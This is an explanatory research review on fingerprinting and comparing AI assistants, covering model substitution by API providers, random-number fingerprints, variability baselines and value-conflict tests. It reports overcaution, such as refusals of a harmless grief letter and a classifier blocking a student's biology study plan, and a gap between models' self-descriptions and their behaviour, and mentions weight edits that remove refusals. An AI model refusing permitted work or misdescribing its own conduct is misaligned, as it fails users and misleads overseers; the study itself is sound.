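The clearest mismatch was an endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Its answers were closest to those of Google's Gemma 4, and the real Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates in similarity. When asked for its name and maker, the endpoint answered Gemma 4 and Google DeepMind in two of three samples. OpenRouter billed three test messages to it at 20, 43 and 24 tokens, the same as for Gemma 4, but billed them at 15, 40 and 21 on other Maverick endpoints. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official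 release and did not address the token counts. The similarity ranking, the stated identity and the token counts are independent kinds of evidence, and together they make substitution by far the most likely explanation.

Another endpoint was advertised as Kimi K2.5, but its answers matched the older Kimi K2. It answered without the hidden reasoning that other K2.5 endpoints produced first. When Parikh switched reasoning off at those endpoints, all three that gave usable answers also matched K2. The provider may well have been running K2.5 with reasoning off, though the fingerprint can't rule out K2 itself.

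The last two cases remain unresolved. Mistral's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 came closest to a newer Mistral model on two of three runs. An endpoint for DeepSeek V4 Flash matched a Qwen model on the first run and Grok 4.5 on the next two. The method has to name one of its 94 models, so inconsistent matches like these may mean that the true model is not among them.

Even a consistent match between two companies' models has more than one possible explanation. The next section discusses an example, the match between Writer's Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

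### Crafted questions and random numbers

Fingerprinting began with more elaborate questions. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) searched for queries that different models answer differently but that each model answers similarly whatever its system prompt. They considered harmful requests, sentences mixing several languages, and "Who created you?". With eight queries and a trained classifier, they identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy.

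The question "Who created you?" helped distinguish models even when the answer was false. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly identified itself as Phi, so the mistake made the two easier to tell apart. A consistent wrong name can help identify a model, but it doesn't show where the model got the name.

A method can score highly on known versions and still fail to trace a model's ancestry. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) ran LLMmap on 22 models derived from others, it ranked the right parent first for only five. A later section covers tests designed for tracing ancestry, which compare a suspected relative with models known to be unrelated.

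More recent methods often use requests for random numbers, because language models are bad at producing them. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models to "name a random number between 1 and 100" up to 30 times. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. GPT-4o divided its answers mainly between 42, 37 and 57.

Bruckner collected answers to ten such tasks in four languages from 165 models. To check whether two sets of answers came from the same model, he calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them for each task and averaged the results. With the threshold set so that both kinds of error were equally common, the test rejected 7.3% of pairs from the same model and accepted 7.3% of pairs from different models (an equal error rate of 7.3%). Identifying a model's family was harder. The nearest other model belonged to the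 same family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, tried to identify models by asking them for short random strings. In a test of 17 models with eight-digit strings, accuracy rose from 68% with one string to 98% with 32.

*One Sequence Is Enough* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) gets a similar amount of evidence from a single reply. The researchers asked each of 51 models for 294 integers between 1 and 355, chosen "by first instinct" and without tools. Their classifier used both the numbers a model preferred and their order, such as the jumps between neighbours and the gaps before a number came up again. It identified the model from one sequence 92.7% of the time, and from only the first 32 integers 50.3% of the time.

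The classifier made 55 errors on 756 test sequences, and in 37 of them it confused two models from the same developer. With four or five sequences per decision, all its errors were of this kind. Some pairs did not become easier to separate with more data. The classifier mistook Gemini 3.7 Flash for Gemini 3.8 Flash in 57% of cases with one sequence and 78% with five, so the two models probably choose numbers in very similar ways.

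The classifier correctly attributed all 84 test sequences from six Claude models to Claude, and it never attributed another developer's sequence to Claude. It got 11 of Kimi K3's 12 sequences right and attributed the other to Mistral Large 4. However, Meng and colleagues did not control the system prompts, settings or interfaces used to collect the sequences. If the data for one model came mostly through one interface, the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the interface.

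### Recognising weights and recognising a character

People have number habits too. Schulz, Baier and colleagues (2021), in *A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation*, had 115 adults call out 300 random digits, one per second, on two occasions 40 minutes apart. On their measure of similarity, two sequences from the same person scored as more alike than two from different people 96.5% of the time. The habits seemed to last for at least a week in the 20 people who came back. They would be a decent way to recognise someone, but people wouldn't consider a tendency to follow 5 with 7 and 9 part of a friend's character.

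The same goes for a model that prefers 47 or names an unusual reptile. A fingerprint gives weight to whatever separates the candidates, however little it matters to users. A rare choice of dessert can therefore count for more than a habit of inventing sources, which these tests don't measure at all. Small favourites are still arguably part of a character, and a user who asks for many stories may notice if every lighthouse keeper is called Elias.

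Two models can have matching fingerprints and very different dispositions. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) tested LLMmap on "abliterated" models, whose weights have been edited to disable refusals. LLMmap generally identified them as the originals. This helps a company catch someone reusing its model without permission, but it doesn't help a regulator who approved the original and would want to know that the edited version will answer dangerous requests, such as how to build a bomb.

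Richardeau and colleagues designed a method to detect such changes. They ask a model for random sequences of two symbols, then try to identify both the model and its configuration, including its system prompt, its temperature and how far its weights have been rounded. With 32 sequences, the method picked the right one of 237 configurations 77% of the time. It almost never mistook one underlying model for another, but it recognised a model playing a conservative only 57% of the time and a model playing a liberal 55% of the time. These political roles were among the hardest things to detect from the sequences, although they would be obvious to anyone who discussed taxes with the assistant.

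This is better evidence than the Ava test that a fingerprint can survive a change of persona. "You are Ava, a friendly assistant" changes the assistant's name but probably little else, since most assistants are already friendly. Signs of a shared system prompt seem more fragile than signs of shared weights. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) tested whether outputs reveal that two services use the same prompt. According to Parikh, adding one sentence about tone lowered the detection score from 0.978 to 0.547 on short, structured outputs.

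A mismatch is weak evidence of different characters for a related reason, which is that a fingerprint test becomes more sensitive with every answer. If a model's true answer probabilities are $P$ and a rival's are $Q$, each new answer from the first model favours it by an average of

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

nats. Suppose that one provider's copy of a model answers "petrichor" 60% of the time and another's 50% of the time, and that both otherwise answer "lavender". No user would notice the difference, and each answer is worth only 0.02 nats. But 300 answers are worth about 6 nats, so a tester who knew both rates could tell the copies apart with odds of roughly 400 to 1. High accuracy may mean that two systems are very different, or only that someone asked a lot of questions.

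Real copies do differ in this way. Zhang and colleagues could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open-weight model, which they attribute to rounded weights and to the low-level software that does the arithmetic. Bruckner compared 34 such pairs and found that ten were further apart than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Some of those providers may have been serving the wrong model, but settings and rounding could explain other cases. Differences caused by settings or rounding are not good evidence that a model's character has changed.

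Kimi K3's number sequences are good evidence that the service Meng and colleagues tested was not just passing on Claude's answers, but they don't show whether Kimi learned its style and behaviour from Claude. A model trained on another model's written answers could pick up its tone, caution and way of handling disagreement, yet still differ in which numbers it gives most often, particularly if the training data included no random numbers.

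## How much does one assistant differ from itself?

An assistant will usually give different answers when a user asks it the same question twice. The answers will probably differ more if the user rewords the question, switches to another language or asks it at the end of a long conversation. A measured distance between two assistants is hard to interpret without knowing the size of this within-model variability.

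Suppose researchers rate the warmth of two assistants' answers on a scale from 1 to 7. The first assistant averages 5.2 and the second 4.6. When the researchers reword their questions, each assistant's score varies with a standard deviation of 0.8. They then use a system prompt to instruct the first assistant to give brisk, professional answers, and its score drops by 0.9, to 4.3. This drop is larger than the original gap of 0.6 between the two assistants, and the first assistant now scores lower than the second.

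The original gap of 0.6 may still be real, but it applies only when the two assistants have no system prompt and the results are averaged over many wordings.

### What can change while the name stays the same

An assistant's behaviour can vary at several levels, and each is the right baseline for a different question:

| What changes | Question for which this is the right baseline |
|---|---|
| The sample (same prompt, new answer) | Is the gap between two assistants more than chance? |
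| The wording or order of the questions | Is the gap about the trait, or about one way of asking? |
| The language | Does a result found in English hold for users elsewhere? |
| The system prompt | Will two products built on these models still differ? |
| The length and subject of the conversation | Will people who use the assistants for hours notice a difference? |
| The reasoning setting | Do the models differ, or only their default settings? |
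| The provider | Is this company serving the model it advertises? |
| The dated release | Does a resemblance hold for "Claude" in general, or for one version? |

The baseline should include every change that the conclusion is meant to hold across. Repeated samples are enough to test whether Kimi K3 differs from Claude Opus 5.5 on one fixed prompt, but the claim that Kimi "has Claude's personality" needs a baseline that includes most of the changes in the table.

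### Setting a gap against the baseline

The simplest method is to divide the distance between two models by the average distance within them:

$$R = \frac{d(A,B)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[d(A,A') + d(B,B')\right]}$$

$A$ and $A'$ are two sets of answers from the same model, collected under whatever change the baseline is meant to cover. If $R$ is about 1, the two models differ about as much as each differs from itself. In the warmth example, a gap of 0.6 divided by a system-prompt shift of 0.9 gives 0.67, assuming the second assistant would shift as much as the first.

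The ratio doesn't show whether a gap could be due to chance. For that, researchers use a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used one based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two answers are. In their version,

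$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are answers from one model and $b$ and $b'$ are answers from the other. The MMD is large when answers from the same model resemble each other more than they resemble the other model's answers.

Suppose one model names gouda as its cheese 80% of the time and cheddar 20%, while another names gouda 30% of the time and cheddar 70%. Let the kernel be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Two answers from the first model match with probability 0.68, two from the second with probability 0.58, and one from each with probability 0.38. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.50. It would be 0 for identical models.

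Exact matches are too rare in longer texts for this kernel to be useful, so Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two texts had the same token or character.

A permutation test then estimates how large the MMD would be by chance alone. The tester pools the answers to each prompt, assigns them to the two models at random and recalculates the MMD, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If 12 of the 1,000 shuffles give an MMD at least as large as the original, the p-value is about 0.01.

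When a study varies several things at once, researchers can split the variance of the scores into parts. For model $m$, wording $q$ and sample $s$, one can write

$$y_{mqs} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_q + \gamma_{mq} + \varepsilon_{mqs}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far the model differs from it, $\beta_q$ is the effect a wording has on every model, $\gamma_{mq}$ is the extra effect it has on one model, and $\varepsilon_{mqs}$ is sampling noise. If the parts are independent, the total variance is the sum of their variances.

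It matters a great deal whether the spread of 0.8 in the warmth example belongs to $\beta$ or to $\gamma$. If a wording makes both assistants warmer by the same amount, the gap of 0.6 stays the same as long as both get the same questions. If the wordings affect each assistant independently, the gap on a single wording has a standard deviation of about 1.1, and the "cooler" assistant would come out warmer on about 30% of wordings. The variance of the estimated gap is then

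$$\frac{2\sigma_\gamma^2}{Q} + \frac{2\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{QS}$$

with $Q$ wordings and $S$ samples of each. Asking the same question a thousand times shrinks only the second term. With twenty wordings and little sampling noise, the standard error falls to about 0.25, which is small enough to make a gap of 0.6 fairly convincing.

### Repeating the same prompt

Sampling alone changes an assistant's wording a good deal. Sun and colleagues compared answers to the same prompts using ROUGE-1, a score for how many words two texts share. Two answers from the same chat assistant scored 0.66 on average, and answers from two different assistants scored 0.50. If distance is defined as one minus the score, answers from different assistants were only about 1.5 times as far apart as answers from the same one. BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare meaning, gives almost the same ratio.

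Yet their classifier told the same assistants apart 97.1% of the time. Both results can hold because ROUGE-1 counts every word equally, including the many that vary between samples, whereas a classifier learns to rely on the features that stay constant within each assistant. A ratio therefore depends on the measure as well as the models.

As a control, Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to separate answers that came from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, under different sampling methods. For pairs of methods, accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 59.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The easiest pair to tell apart was ordinary sampling and greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. When the task was to distinguish five temperatures from 0 to 1, accuracy was 37.9%, compared with 20% for guessing.

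By the formula in the section on attribution, 59.6% accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 0.19, compared with at least 0.986 between ChatGPT and Claude. The control covered only one small model, but the gap is so large that the classifier had almost certainly learned to recognise models rather than sampling settings.

### Rewording, reordering and translating

Personality questionnaires are a common way to compare assistants' characters. A model rates how well statements such as "Is talkative" describe it, usually on a scale of 1 to 5. Researchers disagree about how stable the scores are.

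Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, gave two such questionnaires to models from 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. They tried 250 question orders and 100 paraphrases of each question. Most of these tests used temperature 0, which removes nearly all sampling noise, but changing the order alone could still shift scores considerably. Larger models' scores varied less, but even models above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations of more than 0.3.

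If a model answers "4" nine times in ten and "5" once, its answers to that question have a standard deviation of 0.3. That sounds less alarming than "persistent instability", and averaging over the eight or more questions for each trait should reduce it further if the variations are independent. But 0.3 is large if the two assistants being compared differ by only 0.2. Large models may also be steadier partly because their scores are close to the end of the scale, where there is less room to vary.

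The researchers wrote a second version suited to language models, in which "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects". It was about as unstable as the original, so the instability doesn't seem to come from asking a language model about human feelings.

Other studies report stable profiles. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found very little variation over five trials under neutral conditions, though scores shifted when the prompt described a particular location or event. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also reports relatively stable profiles, with personality traits more stable than symptoms of mental illness.

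Much of this disagreement is about which level to measure. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, sent each of 157 items as a separate request with no conversation history, so earlier questions could not influence later answers. Tosato and colleagues usually kept the earlier questions and answers in the conversation. A model can give nearly the same answers every time when questions are asked in isolation, but still change its answers when the order of those questions changes within a single conversation.

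Shao and colleagues gave seven questionnaires to nine models, five times each in Chinese and English. Profiles from the same model were much more alike than profiles from different models. Within one language, a classifier named the right model up to 84% of the time, against 11% for guessing. A classifier trained on English and tested on Chinese was right up to 78% of the time, and one trained on Chinese and tested on English up to 73%. The profiles therefore changed with language, but not enough to make the models unrecognisable.

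On some measures, the difference between languages was large. Kimi K2 gave no valid answer to 34.1% of items in English, even after five attempts at each, but to only 6.5% in Chinese. The two Claude models left about 3% of items unanswered, so on this measure Kimi K2 in Chinese was much closer to Claude than to itself in English.

The researchers also tried a second version of their instructions, but they collected those answers in June 2026 and the original ones in April. A provider could have updated a model in between, so any differences between the two sets of answers could come from the wording, changes over time, or both.

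### Stable scores that don't measure the trait

Even a perfectly repeatable score may not measure what the questionnaire is supposed to measure. A model might tend to choose high numbers whatever the statement says, and this response bias would repeat from sample to sample. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated the two by comparing statements that point in opposite directions. They describe the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

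$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the trait, $b_i$ is the response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The key $k_j$ is +1 for a statement such as "I worry about things", where agreement means high neuroticism, and −1 for "I keep my cool", where it means low neuroticism. If $\bar{R}_f$ and $\bar{R}_r$ are the average answers to the two kinds of statement, then

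$$\hat\theta_i = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f - \bar{R}_r), \qquad \hat b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f + \bar{R}_r) - m$$

A model that answers 4 to both kinds of statement on a five-point scale has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of +1. If the questionnaire had only the first kind of statement, the model would wrongly appear rather neurotic.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, depending on the trait, but only 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number for every item.

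The sample included many small models, and the ten proprietary ones were less biased, so the percentages may not apply to current leading assistants. The finding is still a problem for any comparison based on questionnaires. In the classification test by Shao and colleagues, for example, a habit of choosing high numbers would help identify a model as well as a real trait would. Low within-model variability makes the ratio $R$ larger, but it doesn't show that the two models differ in character.

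### System prompts and long conversations

Tosato and colleagues also gave models system prompts describing different characters. Models told to answer as someone with antisocial personality disorder or schizophrenia scored lower on traits such as agreeableness and higher on traits such as psychopathy. This shows that a questionnaire score depends on the system prompt as well as the model, though few companies would use such a prompt in a product.

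A conversation can have a similar effect without anyone assigning a role. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that researchers found in 2024 that a Llama 2 model drifted from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured drift inside the model, using its activations, the long lists of numbers with which it represents text. The researchers took the average activations recorded while the model answered as its normal assistant self and subtracted the average recorded while it played other roles. The difference is a direction, and a new answer's position along it shows how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

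Researchers tested three open-weight models in simulated conversations on four subjects, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns per model on each subject. The models stayed close to their usual position in conversations about coding and writing. They moved much further away when the simulated user discussed emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI.

The latest user message predicted 53–77% of the variance in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it moved from its previous answer. Drift in these conversations therefore seems to be mostly a response to that message. This makes it easier to control for, since researchers can end two conversations with the same message.

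Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, did this with real programming sessions, one of which ran to 9,643 steps. At 12 points in that session they copied the conversation, asked the copy an unrelated question and discarded it, so that the questions couldn't affect the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. When asked for its favourite programming language after the filler, a model might say it had no preferences, but after the real session it might choose Python.

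A Claude model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to the usual assistant manner. For 17 of 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler, and the largest average drop was 0.83. Its scores agreed only moderately with those of other judges, but simple counts of phrases such as "as an AI" showed a similar shift.

The drop often appeared at the earliest point tested and did not grow steadily. Text from unrelated sessions had a comparable effect, so the history of one particular session is not the cause. One short exchange reminding the model how to answer restored its usual manner in nearly every case.

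*The Assistant Axis* found only small drift in coding conversations, but those conversations stayed on the task, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with personal questions. A model may keep its usual manner while discussing code and lose some of it when the subject changes. Either way, comparing a fresh chat with one assistant to the end of a long session with another would confuse differences between the assistants with effects of the conversation.

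Questionnaires may miss changes in an assistant's behaviour during a conversation. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played people with different degrees of ADHD. The models' own questionnaire answers barely changed between turns 6 and 18, but observers' ratings of the conversations changed for some personas.

### Reasoning settings, providers and releases

Many assistants can produce hidden reasoning before they answer. Tosato and colleagues found that this generally made questionnaire answers more variable, probably because a model can reason its way to a different conclusion each time. In these tests they used a temperature of 0.6 both with and without reasoning.

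The reasoning setting can also differ between providers, so two people using the same model may be using it in different modes without knowing. Parikh tested 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Eleven produced reasoning on at least 99% of calls, one on 38%, and three on none.

Gao and colleagues used their MMD test to check 31 endpoints that nine companies offered for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They compared each endpoint's answers with those of the weights Meta had published, and 11 differed significantly. On one task, continuing Wikipedia passages, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B had an MMD of 0.03 from the original, about the same as the distance between the original and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

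The samples suggest that Perplexity's Llama produced less varied output and often repeated the same phrases. A measure that compares texts position by position is sensitive to such repetition, which a change in settings alone might cause. This result therefore doesn't mean that the model had become similar to GPT-3.5.

Hidden system prompts can also make an honest provider fail the test. According to Parikh, *AgentProv* (2026) found that Gao and colleagues' test wrongly rejected the correct model 67% of the time when the provider had added a system prompt.

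Testing whether two services are identical is different from finding the model that a service most resembles. Parikh did both for 96 endpoints. A permutation test flagged 22 as different from other providers' versions of the same model, but 18 of the 22 were still closer to the advertised model than to any of the 93 alternatives. The second result is more relevant to most questions about character.

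Releases are the hardest level to define, because a new release usually has new weights and is arguably a different model. Under a single release name, short answers seem fairly stable. When Parikh asked 14 models the same questions again, weeks to three months later, each model's most common answer matched its earlier one 89% of the time. The most common answers in two halves of a single day's responses matched 84% of the time, although each half had fewer samples, which lowers agreement.

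An assistant can change a little or a lot between releases. On Gao and colleagues' measure, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 were close together, but some generations of GPT were not. If two versions of GPT differ more from each other than one of them does from a competitor's model, comparing that model with "GPT" in general makes little sense.

### Two names, one set of answers

The comparison between Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B shows how useful a baseline is. Writer, an American company, sells Palmyra X5 under its own brand and, according to Parikh, has not disclosed which base model, if any, it started from. Qwen3 235B is an open-weight model from Alibaba. Bruckner's study of one-word answers, such as random numbers and colours, found an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.141 between the two models.

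On its own, that number is hard to interpret. Bruckner's other measurements provide the scale:

| Comparison | Distance | Ratio to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of one model's answers (median) | 0.140 | 1.0 |
| Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B | 0.141 | 1.0 |
| The same model from two providers (median) | 0.227 | 1.6 |
| Cogito v2.1 and the nearest DeepSeek model | 0.268 | 1.9 |
| Two different models (median) | 0.463 | 3.3 |

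Palmyra's and Qwen's answers were as similar as two halves of a typical model's own answers, and more similar than a typical model's answers from two different providers. Parikh found the same match with different questions. Palmyra and Qwen were each other's nearest neighbours among 94 models, and Qwen was ahead of the next candidate by 2.3 nats per question, a very large margin.

Parikh points out that this does not prove one model derives from the other. But shared data and similar training seem unlikely to produce a match this close, since they did not produce one in the typical pair of models. Even known relatives were further apart. Cogito v2.1, which its developer trained from a DeepSeek base model, was at a distance of 0.268 from the closest DeepSeek model. One of Nvidia's Nemotron models, which started from Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama, so heavy post-training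 can evidently erase this kind of likeness.

The simplest explanation is that Palmyra X5 runs on Qwen's weights, with little or no further training that affects short answers. Writer could confirm or refute this by describing how it made the model.

The match is also limited to short answers. OpenRouter billed Palmyra X5 at 243 input tokens for a one-line question, so Palmyra probably had a hidden system prompt. That prompt could give it a different tone in longer conversations, even if the two models have the same weights.

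### Too few samples, or too many

A test with few samples can miss a real difference. Gao and colleagues altered models, for example by rounding their weights or adding a watermark, and checked how often their test detected the change. With about ten samples per prompt, it detected the typical alteration 77.4% of the time. A result of "no significant difference" after five samples is therefore hardly evidence that two models are the same.

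For average scores, a common rule of thumb gives the number of independent answers needed from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level:

$$n \approx \frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single answer. If that is 1 point on the warmth scale, a gap of 0.6 takes about 44 answers from each assistant, while a gap of 0.05 takes 6,400.

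Small samples can also make identical models look different. If two people each ask the same model for a random city 15 times, their lists will differ by chance, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them will be above zero. This probably accounts for much of Bruckner's baseline of 0.140. The numerator and denominator of $R$ should therefore come from samples of the same size. Otherwise the ratio may only reflect a difference in sample size.

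In very large samples, by contrast, differences too small to matter can be statistically significant, as also happens with fingerprints. With 6,400 answers, which an AI model can produce in an afternoon, a warmth gap of 0.05 will probably be statistically significant, even though no user would notice it. Gao and colleagues could often detect a single round of extra training on 1,000 examples, even when the training was on code and the test was on Wikipedia passages. A p-value shows how confident one can be that two assistants differ at all, but it does not measure whether the difference matters.

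An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest distance that would still count as negligible. The test then assumes that the true distance is at least that large, and rejects this assumption only if the data show that the distance is smaller. Having too few samples therefore leaves equivalence unproven instead of making the models look the same. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) provides a version of this test for the MMD.

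The margin has to be chosen on grounds other than the test. One natural choice is the distance between two copies of the same model served by different providers, since most people already treat those copies as the same assistant. A later section considers whether an assistant's variation from itself is a good threshold for calling two assistants the same.

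## Do assistants from different developers differ in values and temperament?

Two assistants can write in the same style and still react very differently when a user asks them to praise a bad business plan. Differences in values and temperament are harder to measure than punctuation habits or stated favourites. Researchers ask assistants to describe themselves, make them choose between conflicting values, score what they do in test situations, and have other models probe them in long conversations.

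Assistants from different developers differ most clearly in which harmful requests they carry out, and probably also in how much they do on their own initiative. But two versions of Claude can differ more from each other than a Claude model does from a GPT model, so a comparison of developers is often a comparison of particular releases.

### Asking assistants to describe themselves

Questionnaires are the easiest method to use, but most were written for people. If a model's extraversion score doesn't predict its behaviour, that could be because extraversion is the wrong concept for a language model. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 new questions about things assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for.

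The 25 models came from 17 developers and answered every question 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Contreras found five groups of questions whose answers rose and fell together across models, and treated each group as a trait. He then gave every model 20 ordinary user prompts, five times each. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 answers for the same five traits, and three AI judges rated all 2,500.

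The table shows correlations across the 25 models, where 1 means that two measures rank the models in perfect step and 0 means that they are unrelated:

| Trait | Self-description and human ratings | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user, engages) | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (refuses doubtful requests) | −0.14 | 0.63 |
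| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, offers) | 0.40 | 0.53 |

People and AI judges mostly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves were nearly useless for predicting their behaviour. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while the human raters scored it as almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

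Noisy ratings can hide a real correlation, so it helps to know how high the correlation could have been. If $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two measures (how well each agrees with a repeat of itself), then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

For guardedness, the reliabilities were 0.94 and 0.62, so a perfect match between self-description and conduct would have produced a correlation of about 0.76. Noise therefore can't explain the observed correlation of −0.14. Verbosity is a possible exception, since its human ratings were so noisy that its correlation of 0.40 is about 70% of the maximum. With only 25 models, though, even that correlation could be due to chance.

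Post-training shapes a model's descriptions of itself, as it does the rest of its output. Developers reward answers in which the assistant presents itself as careful and helpful, and they separately reward good handling of requests, so a model's self-description may not match its behaviour. Unlike a person filling in a questionnaire, who can remember how they acted last week, a model in a new conversation has no record of how it treated other users, although it may have learned something about its own habits in training.

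Contreras found that even two kinds of self-description, ratings of statements and multiple-choice questions about imagined situations, ranked the models in unrelated orders on the same traits. If Kimi and Claude had identical questionnaire profiles, that would mostly show that their developers had trained them to describe themselves alike.

### When the same score means different things

Comparing two questionnaire scores also assumes that each question works the same way in both models. This property is called measurement invariance, and *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes it as a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. A common way to write the answer to question $j$ is

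$$x_j = \tau_j + \lambda_j\,\xi + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $\xi$ is the trait, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the answer depends on it, $\tau_j$ is the answer a respondent would give if $\xi$ were zero, and $\varepsilon_j$ is noise. Comparing average scores requires both $\lambda_j$ and $\tau_j$ to be the same for all respondents.

Suppose the statement is "I tend to warn users about risks", and two models are equally cautious, with $\xi = 1$. For model A, $\tau = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, so it answers 3 on average. Model B's developer has trained it to call itself careful however it behaves, so $\tau = 3.5$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, and it answers 3.7. Model B looks more cautious than A, though it isn't. If both models became much more cautious, with $\xi = 3$, A would answer 5 and B only 4.1.

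With people, researchers estimate $\lambda$ and $\tau$ from thousands of respondents who differ in the trait. Comparing two assistants is much harder because each is a single respondent with roughly one level of caution. Researchers could instead use system prompts to raise each model's caution in steps, have people rate the resulting behaviour, and check whether the questionnaire scores rise at the same rate in both.

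There is good evidence that the questions don't work in models as they do in people. In the data that Meyer and colleagues used to separate traits from response bias, people who agreed more with the worried statements tended to agree less with the calm ones, a correlation of −0.82. Across models the correlation was +0.68, so models that agreed more with the worried statements also tended to agree more with the calm ones. The researchers could also change a model's apparent profile by selecting different questions.

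### Making assistants choose between values

A forced choice avoids some of this, because a model can't agree with both sides, but it has its own bias. Meyer and colleagues also gave models tasks such as choosing between two gambles. Some models tended to pick the option with a particular label whatever the gamble was, so a fair test has to swap the labels.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, let models answer freely to avoid using labels. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had AI models write requests that put the two values in conflict. In one request, a user about to address a board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. The assistant has to choose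 between doing what the user asked and protecting the business.

Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus first wrote descriptions of possible answers, from one that strongly opposes a value (0) to one that strongly favours it (6). It then matched each model's answer to the closest description. The disagreement on a request is the standard deviation of the twelve scores, taken for whichever of the two values divides the models more:

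$$D = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{SD}\left(r_1^v, \ldots, r_{12}^v\right)$$

The researchers counted disagreement as high if $D$ was at least 1.5, as when half the models score 2 and the other half score 5. The models disagreed substantially on over 70,000 of more than 300,000 requests. At least one pair of models disagreed significantly on over 220,000, but this is a much weaker result because twelve models form 66 pairs.

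To find out what the models disagreed about, the researchers had Claude 4 Opus compare the twelve answers and name, in its own words, the values that set each one apart. Software then sorted these values into 26 categories. On requests with high disagreement, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity. OpenAI's models favoured efficiency and technical excellence, and Gemini and Grok favoured emotional depth and critical thinking. Differences in some categories did not follow company lines. "Business effectiveness", for example, varied as much as 4.5-fold between individual models.

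An open-ended comparison can reveal a difference that nobody thought to test for, but a judge asked what sets two answers apart will nearly always report a difference, even if both came from the same model. A good control would compare two batches of answers from one model and count the differences the judge reports. The researchers selected the requests because the models disagreed on them, so the results exaggerate how differently the assistants would treat an average user. Since the list of values came from Claude's conversations, it may omit values that only Gemini or Grok tends to express.

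Models also differed in how they refused. OpenAI's o3 refused outright more often than the others, while Claude models usually explained why or offered an alternative. In one request, a grieving user asked for a birthday letter in the voice of their dead father. Three Claude models declined to write as the father, whereas most other models treated the request as harmless.

Some refusals come from a separate filter rather than the model's own dispositions. Claude 4 Opus refused far more requests about biology than Claude 4 Sonnet did, which the researchers attribute to a classifier, a separate program that screens conversations with Opus for biological risks. The classifier blocked even a student's request for a study plan in synthetic biology. Users would notice this difference, but it is weak evidence of a difference in character between the two models.

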